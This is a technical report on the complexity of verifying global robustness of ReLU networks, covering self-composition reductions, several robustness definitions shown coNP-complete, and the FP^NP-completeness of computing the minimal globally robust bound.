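Take ε = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.1. Since swapped pairs need no separate check, it is enough to look for x in class A and x′ in class B, so

V = min(g(x) − 0.1, −g(x′)), with x′ = clip(x + 0.2(v − 1/2)).

| Box input (x, v) | x′ | g(x) | g(x′) | V | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the centre | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 | no violation |
| (0.3, 1) | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.4 | no violation |
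| (0.45, 1) | 0.55 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | violation |
| (0.4, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | violation |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1.1 | no violation |

The third row is the violating pair (0.45, 0.55). In both copies the first unit is on and the second is off, so the pattern of the doubled network is on, off, on, off. For this pattern, the conditions for a violation are linear: x < 1/2, x′ ≥ 1/2 and x′ − x ≤ 0.1, with both inputs between 1/4 and 3/4. The pattern and the two classes are a short proof of non-robustness, like a pattern and a wrong class in the local case.

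The four hidden units allow 16 activation patterns. Only three patterns occur in each copy, which leaves nine combinations. Two of these would need one input below 1/4 and the other above 3/4, so only seven occur within the band. Clipping adds two units and the minimum adds one, so the complete query has seven hidden units if connections may skip layers.

Boetius and Leue's general formalism has the same three parts: a network that generates the inputs from a box, copies of the network under test, and a network that checks the result. The first and last are built by hand, not trained, so that they express the specification exactly. The checking network can also read the inputs, which it needs for a Lipschitz condition, where the allowed change in output depends on the distance between x and x′. The formalism also allows more than two copies. For a fairness condition that the class must not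 depend on a sensitive attribute with A possible values, Boetius and Leue use A copies, one for each value. Two would be enough in principle (worked here), because if the A copies do not all output the same class, some two of them output different classes.

### From global robustness to network equivalence

Wurm gets from the global question to the local one differently, by asking whether two networks compute the same function. Wurm starts from a definition of global robustness that uses scores instead of classes. This property, global output robustness, requires that whenever two inputs are within ε of each other, each score differs by at most δ. The inputs can be any real vectors, so they don't need to be clipped to a domain.

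The reduction builds a network with inputs x and y, each of dimension d.

1. One copy of N runs on x.

2. Three small layers turn each coordinate of y into a perturbation between −ε and ε:

f(yᵢ) = 2ε(ReLU(yᵢ) − ReLU(yᵢ − 1) − 1/2)

3. A second copy of N runs on x + f(y). As x and y vary, this covers every pair of inputs within ε of each other.

4. For each score, two ReLU outputs compute ReLU(Nⱼ(x) − Nⱼ(x + f(y)) − δ) and the same expression with the two scores swapped. Both are 0 exactly when the scores differ by at most δ.

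So N has global output robustness if and only if the new network outputs 0 everywhere, that is, if it is equivalent to a network whose weights are all zero. The published formula for f has the factor ε where it should have 2ε, so it covers only perturbations up to ε/2. The published definition also requires the change to be strictly below δ, whereas the proof, like this section, allows a change of at most δ.

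The steepest slope of g is 4, so with ε = 0.1 the score changes by at most 0.4. The new network is 0 everywhere when δ = 0.4, but not when δ = 0.3, because x = 0.45 and y = 1 give g(0.45) − g(0.55) − 0.3 = 0.1.

Wurm turns equivalence into a local question by feeding the same input to two networks and subtracting their outputs in both orders. If the networks differ at some input, at least one of these differences is positive there. The combined network also has an output with constant score 0. The two original networks are equivalent exactly when this constant output has the highest score at every input, and checking this is a local robustness question around the origin with infinite radius. Under the tie-breaking rule used here, the constant output must come first, because all the scores are 0 when the networks agree. If the inputs lie between 0 and 1, the radius can be finite, because a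 radius of 1/2 around the centre (1/2, …, 1/2) covers the whole domain.

### From a local question to a global one

The reductions so far show that global robustness is no harder than local robustness, up to a polynomial. For the converse, start with a local question about N, x₀ and ε, and put a map T in front of the network that pulls every input into the neighbourhood of x₀. For neighbourhoods measured by the largest change in a coordinate, clipping each coordinate is enough:

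T(x)ᵢ = x₀ᵢ − ε + ReLU(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ + ε) − ReLU(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ − ε)

T leaves inputs inside the neighbourhood unchanged and moves all others to its boundary. The combined network N(T(x)) therefore takes exactly the same values over the whole space as N takes within ε of x₀. So N is locally robust at x₀ if and only if N(T(x)) puts every input in the same class.

Wurm uses such a map for another purpose, to change how distance is measured. If distance is the sum of the absolute coordinate changes, the neighbourhood of the origin is a diamond. Wurm's map clips the coordinates in turn, limiting each absolute value to what remains of ε after the earlier ones. With ε = 1, for instance, the map sends (0.8, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The published formula has a sign error, so it sends a first coordinate of −2 to −3 instead of −1.

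The clipping map T also reduces local robustness to the literal form of global robustness, in which any two inputs within some distance of each other must have the same class (worked here). A classifier that uses more than one class always violates this condition, as shown earlier by dividing a line into short steps. So N(T(x)) satisfies the condition exactly when it uses only one class, which happens exactly when N is locally robust at x₀. In the example with x₀ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, the combined network's score is never below 0.4, so every input is in A. With x₀ = 0.45, the score is 0.6 for all inputs up to 0.35 and −0.2 from 0.55 onwards, so both classes occur.

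It follows that literal global robustness is coNP-complete. Only trivial classifiers satisfy this condition, but checking whether a given network is trivial is hard because the second class may occur only in a tiny region.

### Same class, different running time

Both translations take polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for either question would give one for the other. The doubled network is about twice as large as the original, plus the units for clipping and comparison, and doubling a network's size increases a polynomial time bound by at most a constant factor.

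But the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case, so doubling the number of units matters much more for them. A method that tries all 2ˢ patterns of a network with s hidden units has to try 2²ˢ patterns for two copies. With 300 hidden units, the number rises from 2³⁰⁰ to 2⁶⁰⁰. Membership in the same complexity class does not determine whether a better method could avoid this increase. The translation from local to global enlarges the network much less, since it adds only two units per input coordinate and no second copy.

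### Networks applied many times

All these arguments assume that the problem description includes the whole network, so its length grows with the number of hidden units. A recurrent system, such as a controller that acts repeatedly, may instead apply one small network many times, with each output becoming the next input. The number of applications, like a large weight, is short in binary even when it is large. But writing out a million applications as a single feed-forward network would take a million copies, and the activation pattern would have to cover all of them, so it would no longer be a short proof.

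Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, determine how hard it is to decide whether such a system can reach a bad region from a given set of starting points. Their networks have four inputs, four outputs and at most four units in each hidden layer. The answer depends on how the question limits the number of applications:

- If the limit is in unary, as a string of that many marks, the problem is NP-complete, as for an ordinary network.
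- If the limit is in binary, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is the counterpart of NP in which the proofs, and the time to check them, may be exponential in the length of the question.
- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it in all cases.

The hardness proof makes the network simulate a Turing machine, applying the network a fixed number of times for each step of the machine. The network stores the machine's tape as a base-4 fraction, writing each 0 on the tape as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. The tape 01, for example, becomes 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16. Most numbers between 0 and 1 contain other digits and correspond to no tape, just as an input of 0.5 to the CNF network corresponds to no truth value. To exclude these inputs, the network's fourth coordinate starts at 0, rises as soon as the machine reads an invalid digit and never falls again,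 so they cannot count as successful runs.

These results are about whether a bad run exists, whereas certifying safety means showing that none does. Certification is also undecidable if there is no limit. With a limit written in binary, it unconditionally has no polynomial-time algorithm, because P is known to be smaller than NEXP. Self-composition still works for repeated networks, because applying the doubled network k times gives the same result as applying each copy k times, but the resulting question about a single run is no longer in coNP.

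## Which definitions of global robustness stay coNP-complete?

Deciding whether a ReLU network is globally robust is coNP-complete under all the usual definitions. These definitions differ in which pairs of inputs count as violations, and therefore in which networks are robust.

The same argument shows that deciding global robustness is in coNP under all of these definitions. As with the doubled network, the activation patterns of both runs and the two classes form a short proof of a violation, because each definition adds only linear conditions on the scores. Hardness needs a separate proof for each definition, because weakening or strengthening a hard condition can make it easy.

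Unless stated otherwise, inputs have coordinates between 0 and 1, and distance is the largest change in any coordinate. M is again the CNF network. Its output reaches m if the formula φ is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 if φ is unsatisfiable. In both cases, the output is 0 at the centre (1/2, …, 1/2).

### Same class for every close pair

The literal definition requires any two inputs within ε of each other to have the same class. Only a classifier that gives every input the same class meets this requirement, as shown earlier by dividing a line into short steps, so g fails for every positive ε.

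The coNP-completeness of this definition already follows from the clipping map, but the CNF network gives a direct proof, worked out for this report. Let class 1 have the constant score m − 1/2 and class 2 the score M(x). The centre is in class 1. Class 2 occurs only if M exceeds m − 1/2 somewhere, which happens exactly when φ is satisfiable. So for every ε, the network has a single class exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. In 2026, Wurm proved the corresponding result for scores, that deciding whether a ReLU network computes a constant function is coNP-complete. The proof uses the network ReLU(M − (m − 1)), which is 0 everywhere if φ is unsatisfiable and takes both values 0 and 1 otherwise.

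In 2024, Wurm described an exception for classifiers with ties. Suppose a tied input may count as a member of any of the tied classes. Let the score of class 1 be 0 up to x = −1, rise to 1/2 at x = −1/2, stay there until x = 1/2, and rise to 1 at x = 1. The score of class 2 is 1 minus this. Class 2 wins to the left of −1/2, class 1 wins to the right of 1/2, and the two classes tie on the strip between them. Any two inputs at most 1 apart then have a top-scoring class in common, although the classifier isn't constant. (The published formula has x − 1 where it needs x on the last rising piece. It also claims robustness for neighbourhoods of radius 1, but the neighbourhood of 0 with that radius contains −0.9 and 0.9, which have no top class in common. The largest radius that works is 1/2.)

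Wurm calls such functions very artificial, since ordinary training does not produce whole regions of exact ties. Allowing ties doesn't make the problem easier either (worked out here). We again use the scores m − 1/2 and M(x), with ε = 1/2. If φ is satisfiable, the centre belongs only to class 1 and a satisfying assignment belongs only to class 2, and these points are exactly 1/2 apart.

The short-step argument also works only if every point on the line is a possible input. If pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and ε is smaller than 1/255, no two different images are within ε of each other, so every classifier satisfies the definition. Categorical features, such as a person's gender, leave similar gaps between inputs. Two earlier methods divide the input space by categorical features and compare only inputs in the same part. Athavale and colleagues (2024) consider these methods suitable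 for checking fairness but not robustness, because the methods still forbid any class change caused by continuous features alone.

### Bounded change in the scores

Wurm's global output robustness replaces classes with scores:

for all x and x′ within ε of each other, and every class i: |Nᵢ(x′) − Nᵢ(x)| ≤ δ.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* applies this definition to one output at a time, over a box of inputs. Its example is an adaptive cruise control system, whose actions should not change drastically when its surroundings change only slightly. Such a controller outputs actions, so there may be no classes to compare.

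The two activation patterns, the output i and the direction of the change are enough to show a violation, because the remaining conditions are linear.

Wurm proved hardness in 2024 with an earlier, deeper version of the CNF network. The output can always be 0, and it can be m exactly when φ is satisfiable. The largest difference between two outputs is therefore m if φ is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise, so δ = m − 1/2 separates the two cases. Wurm sets ε to infinity so that any two inputs can be compared, but ε = 1/2 is enough (derived here) because every satisfying assignment is 1/2 away from the centre. In the example formula with three clauses, moving from the centre to (1, 0, 0) raises M from 0 to 3, which is more than δ = 2.5.

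The network ReLU(M − (m − 1)) gives a stronger result (derived here). With ε = 1/2, its largest output change is 1 if φ is satisfiable and 0 if it is not. Any algorithm that estimated this change to within a constant factor would therefore determine whether φ is satisfiable, so no polynomial-time algorithm can compute such an estimate unless P = NP.

g satisfies the definition with ε = 0.1 exactly when δ ≥ 0.4. A related definition bounds the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, instead of the output change.

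Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a bound on score changes does not express what users want, which is for the class to stay the same. For example, adding 100x to both scores of g changes no class and no confidence, but a step of 0.1 can now change each score by 10. A small δ also does not prevent class changes near a decision boundary, though it does protect inputs further away. If each score changes by at most δ, the lead of one class over another changes by at most 2δ, so every input with confidence above 2δ keeps its class (derived here).

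### No class change from a confident input

The next definition states this protection directly. For a confidence level δ > 0, it requires that

for all x and x′ within ε of each other: if the confidence at x is at least δ, then class(x′) = class(x).

Inputs near a decision boundary have low confidence and are exempt, so classifiers with several classes can pass. For g and ε = 0.1, the input 0.4 has confidence 0.4, and a change of 0.1 can move it to 0.5, which is in class B. No input with higher confidence can change class, so g fails at δ = 0.4 and passes for every larger δ.

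Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen apply the condition to one class at a time and allow perturbations besides small changes to each pixel. Changing the brightness adds the same unknown amount to every pixel, which is still linear. Translation shifts the image by a whole number of pixels, so the proof of a violation can include the shift. But a contrast change that multiplies every pixel by an unknown factor creates products of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot express. Membership in coNP would therefore need another argument.

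They also define a targeted version, which forbids only changes to a chosen class. For example, a designer may accept that a perturbed image of a dog is classified as a cat, but not as a truck. Athavale and colleagues' 2024 version uses softmax confidence and a separate tolerance for each input coordinate.

The literal definition was hard because a second class may occur only in a tiny region. This raises the question of whether confidence-based robustness is easier for networks that are known to use both classes. It is not (worked here). Give the CNF network an additional input t between 0 and 1, which the perturbation leaves unchanged. Class 1 has the score m·t, class 2 has the score M(x), ε is 1/2 and δ is m. Since both scores lie between 0 and m, an input can have confidence m in only two ways:

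- t = 1 and M(x) = 0. The input is in class 1. Perturbing x can raise M to m at most, which gives a tie, and ties go to class 1. The class never changes.
- t = 0 and M(x) = m. The input is in class 2, and φ must be satisfiable. By the rounding property of M, some satisfying assignment also has M = m, and moving from there to the centre lowers M to 0. The scores tie at 0, so the class changes to 1.

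The network is therefore robust at δ = m exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. Both classes occur for every φ, because every input with t = 1 is in class 1, and an input with t = 0 is in class 2 if x is an assignment that satisfies at least one clause. Since there are only two classes, the same proof covers the targeted version with class 1 as the target.

The proof works without the tie and without protecting the input t. Adding 1/4 to the score of class 1 and lowering δ to m − 1/4 removes the tie. Replacing each CNF input xₐ by 1/2 + 4m(xₐ − 1/2) before it enters M makes ε = 1/(8m) enough to get from a satisfying assignment to the centre. Perturbing t by this ε changes m·t by at most 1/8, so t no longer needs protection. If φ is unsatisfiable, a confident input in class 1 still has a class 1 score of at least m − 3/8 after the perturbation, while M is at most m − 1, so the input stays in class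 1.

A drawback of this definition is that a suitable δ depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying both scores of g by 10 leaves every class unchanged but raises the critical confidence from 0.4 to 4. Softmax confidence has the same problem, since the same scaling raises it from 0.60 to 0.98 at x = 0.4. The confidence levels at which different networks are robust are therefore hard to compare. The condition also holds trivially if δ is too high. The confidence of g never exceeds 1, so g passes for any δ above 1 because there are no inputs to check.

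### Both predictions confident

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues called the previous definition asymmetric, because it requires confidence only at x, and proposed a symmetric one. Written with the margin as confidence, it requires that

for all x and x′ within ε of each other: if the confidence is at least δ at both x and x′, then class(x′) = class(x).

Suppose a network classifies a photo as a dog with 95% softmax confidence, but as a cat with 60% after a few pixels change. At a confidence level of 80%, the asymmetric definition counts this pair as a violation and the symmetric one does not. Athavale and colleagues argue that ignoring the pair is reasonable if the system rejects predictions below 80% or passes them to a person, since nobody would then act on the cat prediction. The asymmetric definition gives such a system no additional protection, because it also allows the confidence of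 the dog prediction to drop until the system rejects it, but it does protect users who act on every prediction.

Asymmetric robustness at one level implies symmetric robustness at the same level and all higher ones. Athavale and colleagues show with a small example that the converse fails. Their network has one input x and outputs the scores x and 0. A softmax level of 0.75 corresponds to a margin of ln 3, or about 1.10, so confident inputs in different classes are at least 2.20 apart. With ε = 1.5 the network is therefore symmetrically robust, but it is not asymmetrically robust, because the confident input 1.1 can be moved to −0.4, which is in the other class.

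With ε = 0.1, g fails the symmetric definition at δ = 0.2 because both inputs in the pair (0.45, 0.55) have confidence 0.2. If either input moves further from the boundary to raise its confidence, the other must move closer to the boundary to stay within ε, so g satisfies the definition for every δ above 0.2. This threshold is half that of the asymmetric definition.

The network with the scores m·t and M(x) also shows that the symmetric definition is hard, again with ε = 1/2 but now with δ = m/2 (worked here). If φ is satisfiable, set t = 1/2, so that class 1 has the score m/2. The centre is then in class 1 and a satisfying assignment is in class 2, both with confidence m/2, so the pair is a violation. Conversely, any violation needs

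m·t − M(x) ≥ m/2 and M(x′) − m·t ≥ m/2.

Adding these gives M(x′) − M(x) ≥ m, which is impossible if φ is unsatisfiable. Both classes have confident inputs for every φ, so the difficulty does not come from a shortage of them. In class 1, the centre with t = 1 has confidence m. For class 2, given any assignment and its opposite, each clause is true under at least one of them, so one of the two satisfies at least half of the clauses. With t = 0, that assignment has confidence at least m/2.

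Allowing ties in the literal definition has a similar effect. With two classes, two inputs share no top class exactly when they are classified differently, each with positive confidence. Wurm's strip of ties therefore has zero confidence, and the symmetric definition exempts it at every positive δ.

### The definitions side by side

Every definition in the table is coNP-complete. The third column gives the scores used in the hardness proof, and the last column gives the result for g with ε = 0.1.

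| Definition | A violation is a close pair with | Scores in the hardness proof | Result for g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal global robustness | different classes | m − 1/2 and M(x) | fails |
| Literal, with ties allowed | no top class in common | m − 1/2 and M(x) | fails |
| Global output robustness | some score differing by more than δ | M(x), with δ = m − 1/2 | holds for δ ≥ 0.4 |
| Asymmetric, confidence-based | confidence ≥ δ at x, and x′ in another class | m·t and M(x), with δ = m | holds for δ > 0.4 |
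| Asymmetric, targeted | confidence ≥ δ at x, and x′ in the target class | m·t and M(x), with δ = m | holds for δ > 0.4 (target B) or δ ≥ 0.4 (target A) |
| Symmetric, confidence-based | confidence ≥ δ at both, and different classes | m·t and M(x), with δ = m/2 | holds for δ > 0.2 |

These results rely on the margin as the measure of confidence, on distances that linear conditions can describe, and on exact arithmetic.

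### Softmax confidence

With two classes, softmax confidence is above κ exactly when the margin is above ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This condition is linear in the scores, but the logarithm is irrational for every rational κ between 1/2 and 1. The standard results on linear programming apply to rational coefficients. A user can avoid the problem by choosing a rational threshold for the margin instead of choosing κ.

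With more classes, the softmax confidence of class j is above κ exactly when

the sum of e^(Nₖ(x) − Nⱼ(x)) over all other classes k is less than (1 − κ)/κ.

This is no longer linear, so neither the linear program nor Sontag's theorem applies. Wurm warned in 2024 that activation functions similar to the exponential might make verification as hard as Tarski's exponential problem, which is not known to be decidable. That warning is about networks that can feed exponentials into further layers. Softmax confidence uses exponentials only after the last layer, so the problem may well be much easier, but this does not prove that the problem is in coNP.

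The problem remains coNP-hard under this change (derived here). For a fixed κ above 1/2, we multiply the scores m·t and M(x) by a rational number a such that a(m − 1) < ln(κ/(1 − κ)) < a·m. For three clauses and κ = 0.75, a = 1/2 works. With t = 0, a satisfying assignment gives class 2 a margin of 1.5 and a softmax confidence of 0.82. If the formula is unsatisfiable, class 2 has a margin of at most 1 and a softmax confidence of at most 0.73, which is below κ.

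In 2024, Athavale and colleagues approximated softmax using the sigmoid S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For c classes, the softmax confidence lies between S(margin − ln(c − 1)) and S(margin). The paper has a plus sign in the lower bound, which cannot be right, because for the scores (1, 0, 0) it would give 0.84, although the softmax confidence is only 0.58. They then replaced the sigmoid with a piecewise linear function of 35 segments, with an error of at most 0.005. The approximate network is piecewise linear, so deciding its robustness is again in coNP.

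The answer carries over to the real network only with a safety margin. To prove the real network robust above κ, the method must prove the approximate one robust above κ − b, where

b = (c − 2)/(√(c − 1) + 1)² + 0.01.

The value of b is 0.01 for two classes, about 0.18 for three, and 0.51 for ten. Suppose a network has ten classes, and on some input one competing class scores ln 3 below the top class while the others score far lower. The softmax confidence is close to 0.75, but the lower bound is only 0.25. The theorem does not cover this input, because it assumes that the approximate confidence is above 1/2. The method therefore suits networks with two or three classes much better than networks with ten.

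### Other ways of measuring distance

The L∞ norm measures distance by the largest absolute change in any coordinate, and the L1 norm by the sum of the absolute changes. Linear conditions can describe both. The Lᵖ norm is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, so L2 is Euclidean distance. Since g has only one input variable, all these norms give the same distance between any two of its inputs.

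The problem is coNP-hard in the ℓp norm for every p ≥ 1, by an argument worked out for this report. A satisfying assignment is at most n/2 from the centre in any of these norms, so the two points are close enough when ε = n/2. If φ is unsatisfiable, the proofs work for any ε with t unchanged.

Membership in coNP is less clear. Wurm noted in 2024 that the linear-programming proof fails for L2, and suggested that norms other than L1 and L∞ move the problem's complexity from NP towards ∃ℝ. The class ∃ℝ contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and researchers believe it is larger than NP.

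For L2 neighbourhoods of the inputs, however, the problem stays in coNP (worked here). If we fix the two activation patterns and the classes, and for now treat the strict conditions on the scores as non-strict, the possible values of v = x′ − x form a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. We then need to know whether this polyhedron contains a v of length at most ε. The shortest v is the foot of a perpendicular from the origin to one of the faces. Linear equations with rational coefficients determine this point, so its coordinates are rational numbers of polynomial length.

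The proof of a violation can therefore contain v itself, along with the patterns and classes. The verifier compares the squared length of v with ε² and substitutes x + v for x′, which leaves a linear program in x. The shortest v may fail one of the strict conditions, in which case every violating v is longer. If one of these has length at most ε, a small step from the shortest v towards it gives a violating v that is still short enough and can be written in polynomially many bits. The proof could even leave v out, because finding the shortest v is a convex quadratic program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

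In 2026, Wurm proved that inversion resistance is coNP-complete in the Lᵖ norm for every fixed positive integer p. This result sounds more general but covers a different case. Inversion resistance is a privacy property that requires all inputs whose outputs fall in a given region to be within δ of each other. A violation is a pair of such inputs more than δ apart, so the task is to maximise a distance over a polyhedron. If the distance is bounded, its maximum is at a corner, whose coordinates have polynomial length.

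The same reasoning places global output robustness in coNP when an Lᵖ norm measures the change in the scores and L1 or L∞ measures the change in the inputs. It does not apply to Lᵖ neighbourhoods of the inputs, where a violation is a pair of inputs that are close together. The shortest difference v between two such inputs usually lies inside a face rather than at a corner, and for p = 3 it can be irrational. For instance, the point on the line v₁ + 2v₂ = 1 closest to the origin in the L3 norm has v₂ = √2·v₁. If this point is at distance exactly ε, no rational v on the line is within ε of the origin. Neither argument therefore settles the case of L3 neighbourhoods.

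### Finite precision

Computers round numbers, so the network that runs is not quite the one that an exact verifier checks. Wurm reports that in 2026 Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer studied verification for networks evaluated in fixed-point or floating-point arithmetic, and found it to be PSPACE-complete for specifications written in the language of bit vectors. PSPACE contains all problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and includes both coNP and Σ₂ᵖ.

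All the definitions of global robustness above remain in coNP under finite precision, provided the number of bits per value is at most polynomial in the size of the problem (worked here). The pair (x, x′) is then a short proof of a violation, which can be checked by running the rounded network on both inputs and comparing the classes, scores or confidences. Rounding alone therefore does not explain the higher complexity, which presumably comes from what bit-vector specifications can express, or from a description that gives the number of bits very compactly.

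## How hard is it to compute the minimal globally robust bound?

Checking confidence-based robustness requires choosing a level δ, and a network's designer seldom knows which level to choose. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore look for what they call the minimal globally robust bound, the smallest δ at which the network satisfies the asymmetric definition. Computing this bound is complete for FP^NP, the functions that a polynomial-time algorithm can compute using an NP solver. The bound's definition only appears to alternate quantifiers; a real alternation would suggest a problem one level above coNP.

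### A minimum and a maximum

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen first state the task as a minimisation, their Problem 1: find the least δ such that

for all x and all x′ within ε of x: if the confidence at x is at least δ, then x′ has the same class as x.

The bound is at most t if there exists a δ ≤ t such that the robustness condition holds for all x and x′. This has the form of a question in Σ₂ᵖ. The formal definition also requires that the network fail the condition at every smaller δ, meaning that for every smaller δ, there exist x and x′ that violate it. This second requirement has the form of a question in Π₂ᵖ.

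They say the problem is harder than local verification because a verifier has to reason about a very large space of unknown inputs even for one value of δ, and finding the minimum requires doing this for many values.

Standard mixed-integer solvers cannot handle Problem 1, because its constraint says "for all" over a continuous range. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen therefore solve a second problem, Problem 2, which asks for the largest δ such that

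there exist x and x′ within ε of each other such that the confidence at x is at least δ and x′ has left the class of x.

This largest value is the maximal non-robust confidence δ*. Both quantifiers are now "there exists".

Problem 2 counts x′ as having left its class as soon as another class ties with it. For g with ε = 0.1, the input 0.4 in class A and the input 0.6 in class B can both reach the tie at 0.5. Both have confidence 0.4, so δ* = 0.4. Under the usual tie-breaking rule, 0.5 belongs to B, so the input 0.6 would keep its class. Inputs just below 0.6 could still cross into A, and their confidences get arbitrarily close to 0.4 without reaching it. Counting ties as exits, as the rest of this analysis does, guarantees that a largest value exists.

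The minimum in Problem 1, by contrast, does not exist over the real numbers. For g, it would be the smallest real number above 0.4, which does not exist. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen avoid this problem by adding a precision term Δ, the smallest difference that the computer's number format can represent. They prove that the minimal bound is δ* + Δ. If the perturbation never changes a class, Problem 2 has no solution, so they set δ* to 0 and the minimal bound is Δ.

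At the other extreme, if perturbations can turn any input into any other, δ* is the highest confidence the network reaches. For example, g has δ* = 1 when ε = 1. Exact arithmetic has no smallest step Δ, so the problem is to compute δ* itself.

### Why the alternation disappears

A higher δ leaves fewer inputs to check, so a network that is robust for one δ is robust for every higher δ. If it is robust for some δ ≤ t, it is therefore also robust for δ = t. This means the question "does a δ ≤ t exist such that for all x and x′…" has the same answer as the "for all" part with δ = t, so the existential quantifier is unnecessary.

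This argument needs candidates that are ordered from worst to best. It fails for Wurm's backdoor triggers because no single trigger can represent all the others, and detecting such triggers is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

Three questions about δ* remain, and each belongs to a familiar class:

- Is δ* ≥ t? This is in NP, because the two activation patterns and the two classes are again a short proof.
- Is δ* = k? This is in D^p. It combines the NP condition δ* ≥ k with the coNP condition that no input with confidence above k can leave its class.
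- What is δ*? This is in FP^NP, by binary search.

Binary search on a real number could in principle go on forever. It stops here because δ* is the optimum of a linear program (worked here). Suppose we know the two activation patterns, the class j of x and the class l that catches up with it. Then we maximise δ subject to

- Nⱼ(x) − Nₖ(x) ≥ δ for every class k other than j;
- Nₗ(x′) ≥ Nⱼ(x′);
- |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ ε for every coordinate i, with both inputs in the domain;
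- the linear conditions that describe the two activation patterns.

For g, when the class is A and the pattern is "on, off" in both runs, the program maximises 2 − 4x subject to 2 − 4x′ ≤ 0 and x′ − x ≤ 0.1, with both inputs between 1/4 and 3/4. The optimum is 0.4, at x = 0.4 and x′ = 0.5.

There are exponentially many of these programs, and δ* is the largest of their optima. Each optimum is a fraction with polynomially many digits, so the denominator of δ* is at most some number Q that also has polynomially many digits. Two different fractions with denominators up to Q are at least 1/Q² apart. Each query "is δ* ≥ t?" halves the interval that can contain δ*. After polynomially many queries the interval is shorter than 1/Q², so δ* is the only fraction in it with a denominator up to Q, and the method of continued fractions finds it.

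For example, suppose we know that δ* for g lies between 0 and 1 and has a denominator of at most 5. The solver returns no for t = 1/2, yes for 1/4, yes for 3/8 and no for 7/16. The only fraction between 3/8 and 7/16 with a denominator of at most 5 is 2/5, so δ* = 2/5.

There are exponentially many possible confidence levels, but the algorithm tests only polynomially many of them. It can also find a worst pair of inputs. It checks whether some violation with confidence δ* has the first hidden unit on, fixes that unit accordingly, and repeats this for the remaining units in both activation patterns. It fixes the two classes in the same way, then solves one linear program to find x and x′.

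According to *Generalizations of Opt P to the polynomial hierarchy*, a function that takes a single maximum over the branches of a nondeterministic computation can be computed with an NP solver, and each further alternation between maximum and minimum adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problem 2 is in the first case because it takes one maximum over x and x′ together.

### Encoding weighted satisfiability

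Membership in FP^NP only gives an upper limit on the difficulty of computing δ*. To show that this problem is among the hardest in the class, we can encode weighted MAX-SAT in a network. In weighted MAX-SAT, each clause of a formula has a positive integer weight, and the task is to find OPT, the largest total weight of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy.

We adapt the network with scores m·t and M(x) from the earlier hardness proofs by multiplying each clause's value in the CNF network by its weight before adding the values up (worked here). Let M_w(x) be the result and W the sum of all weights. By the same rounding argument as for M, the maximum of M_w is OPT. At the centre (1/2, …, 1/2), M_w is still 0.

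Class 1 gets the score W·t and class 2 the score M_w(x). The perturbation can move each formula input by up to 1/2 and leaves t unchanged. Then δ* = OPT, for the following reasons:

- δ* is at least OPT. Set t = 0 and let x be the best assignment. This input is in class 2 with confidence OPT. Moving x to the centre lowers M_w to 0, which ties with W·t.
- No class 2 input has confidence above OPT, because M_w(x) − W·t is at most OPT.
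- No class 1 input with confidence above OPT can leave its class. To leave, it needs an x′ with M_w(x′) ≥ W·t. This forces W·t to be at most OPT, and the confidence W·t − M_w(x) cannot be higher than W·t.

For example, if the clause "a" has weight 5 and the clause "not a" has weight 3, then W = 8 and OPT = 5. With t = 0 and a = 1, the scores are 0 and 5, and moving a to 1/2 makes them 0 and 0. The input with t = 1 and a = 1/2 has a higher confidence of 8, but the perturbation can raise the score of class 2 only to 5, so it cannot change the input's class.

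The textbook chapter *The Polynomial Hierarchy* proves that computing OPT is FP^NP-complete, even if the algorithm need not produce the assignment. It credits Krentel's work from 1986 and 1988 with establishing the link between this class and optimisation. A translation between functions has two parts. The first turns the input of the original problem into a network, and the second recovers the original answer from δ*. Since both parts take polynomial time here, computing δ* is FP^NP-complete.

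A single maximum can replace a series of queries, even if each query depends on the previous answers. The chapter's proof starts with an algorithm that queries an NP solver and replaces the solver with guesses. The resulting program checks a satisfying assignment for each guessed "yes" but requires no evidence for a guessed "no". It writes its guesses as a binary number, with 1 for "yes" and the first guess as the leading digit, followed by the algorithm's result.

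The largest number that the program can produce contains the correct answers. A wrong "yes" fails the check. If the first mistake is a wrong "no", changing it to "yes" gives a larger number, whatever digits follow. The chapter then describes the possible runs of the program by a formula and gives each of its clauses weight 2ⁿ, where n is the length of the output. A further clause for each output digit i requires that digit to be 1 and has weight 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. These further clauses weigh 2ⁿ − 1 in total, less than a single clause of the formula. So the best assignment first satisfies the whole formula and then makes the output as large as possible. In the translation to networks, the last n binary digits of δ* are therefore the output. (The clauses may have any number of literals, because the CNF network caps the value of each clause at 1.)

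The weights matter in this proof because without them OPT is at most the number of clauses m, so about log m queries are enough to find it. The chapter shows that the unweighted problem is complete for a smaller class, in which the number of queries is logarithmic in the input length. The network does not need large numbers, however, since a chain of i doubling layers multiplies a value by 2ⁱ (worked here).

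### Checking an exact value

Deciding whether δ* = k is also among the hardest problems in its class, D^p. The proof starts from SAT-UNSAT, the problem of deciding, given two formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is unsatisfiable. *The Polynomial Hierarchy* proves that SAT-UNSAT is D^p-complete and gives a trick for combining the two formulas, which also works for δ* (worked out here).

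The best assignment for an unsatisfiable formula may leave one clause unsatisfied or many, and the trick makes that number exactly one. It adds a new literal z to every clause, and adds one more clause, "not z". Setting z to true satisfies every clause except the new one. Satisfying all of them requires z to be false, which works only if the original formula is satisfiable. The best assignment therefore leaves no clause unsatisfied if the original formula is satisfiable and exactly one if it is not.

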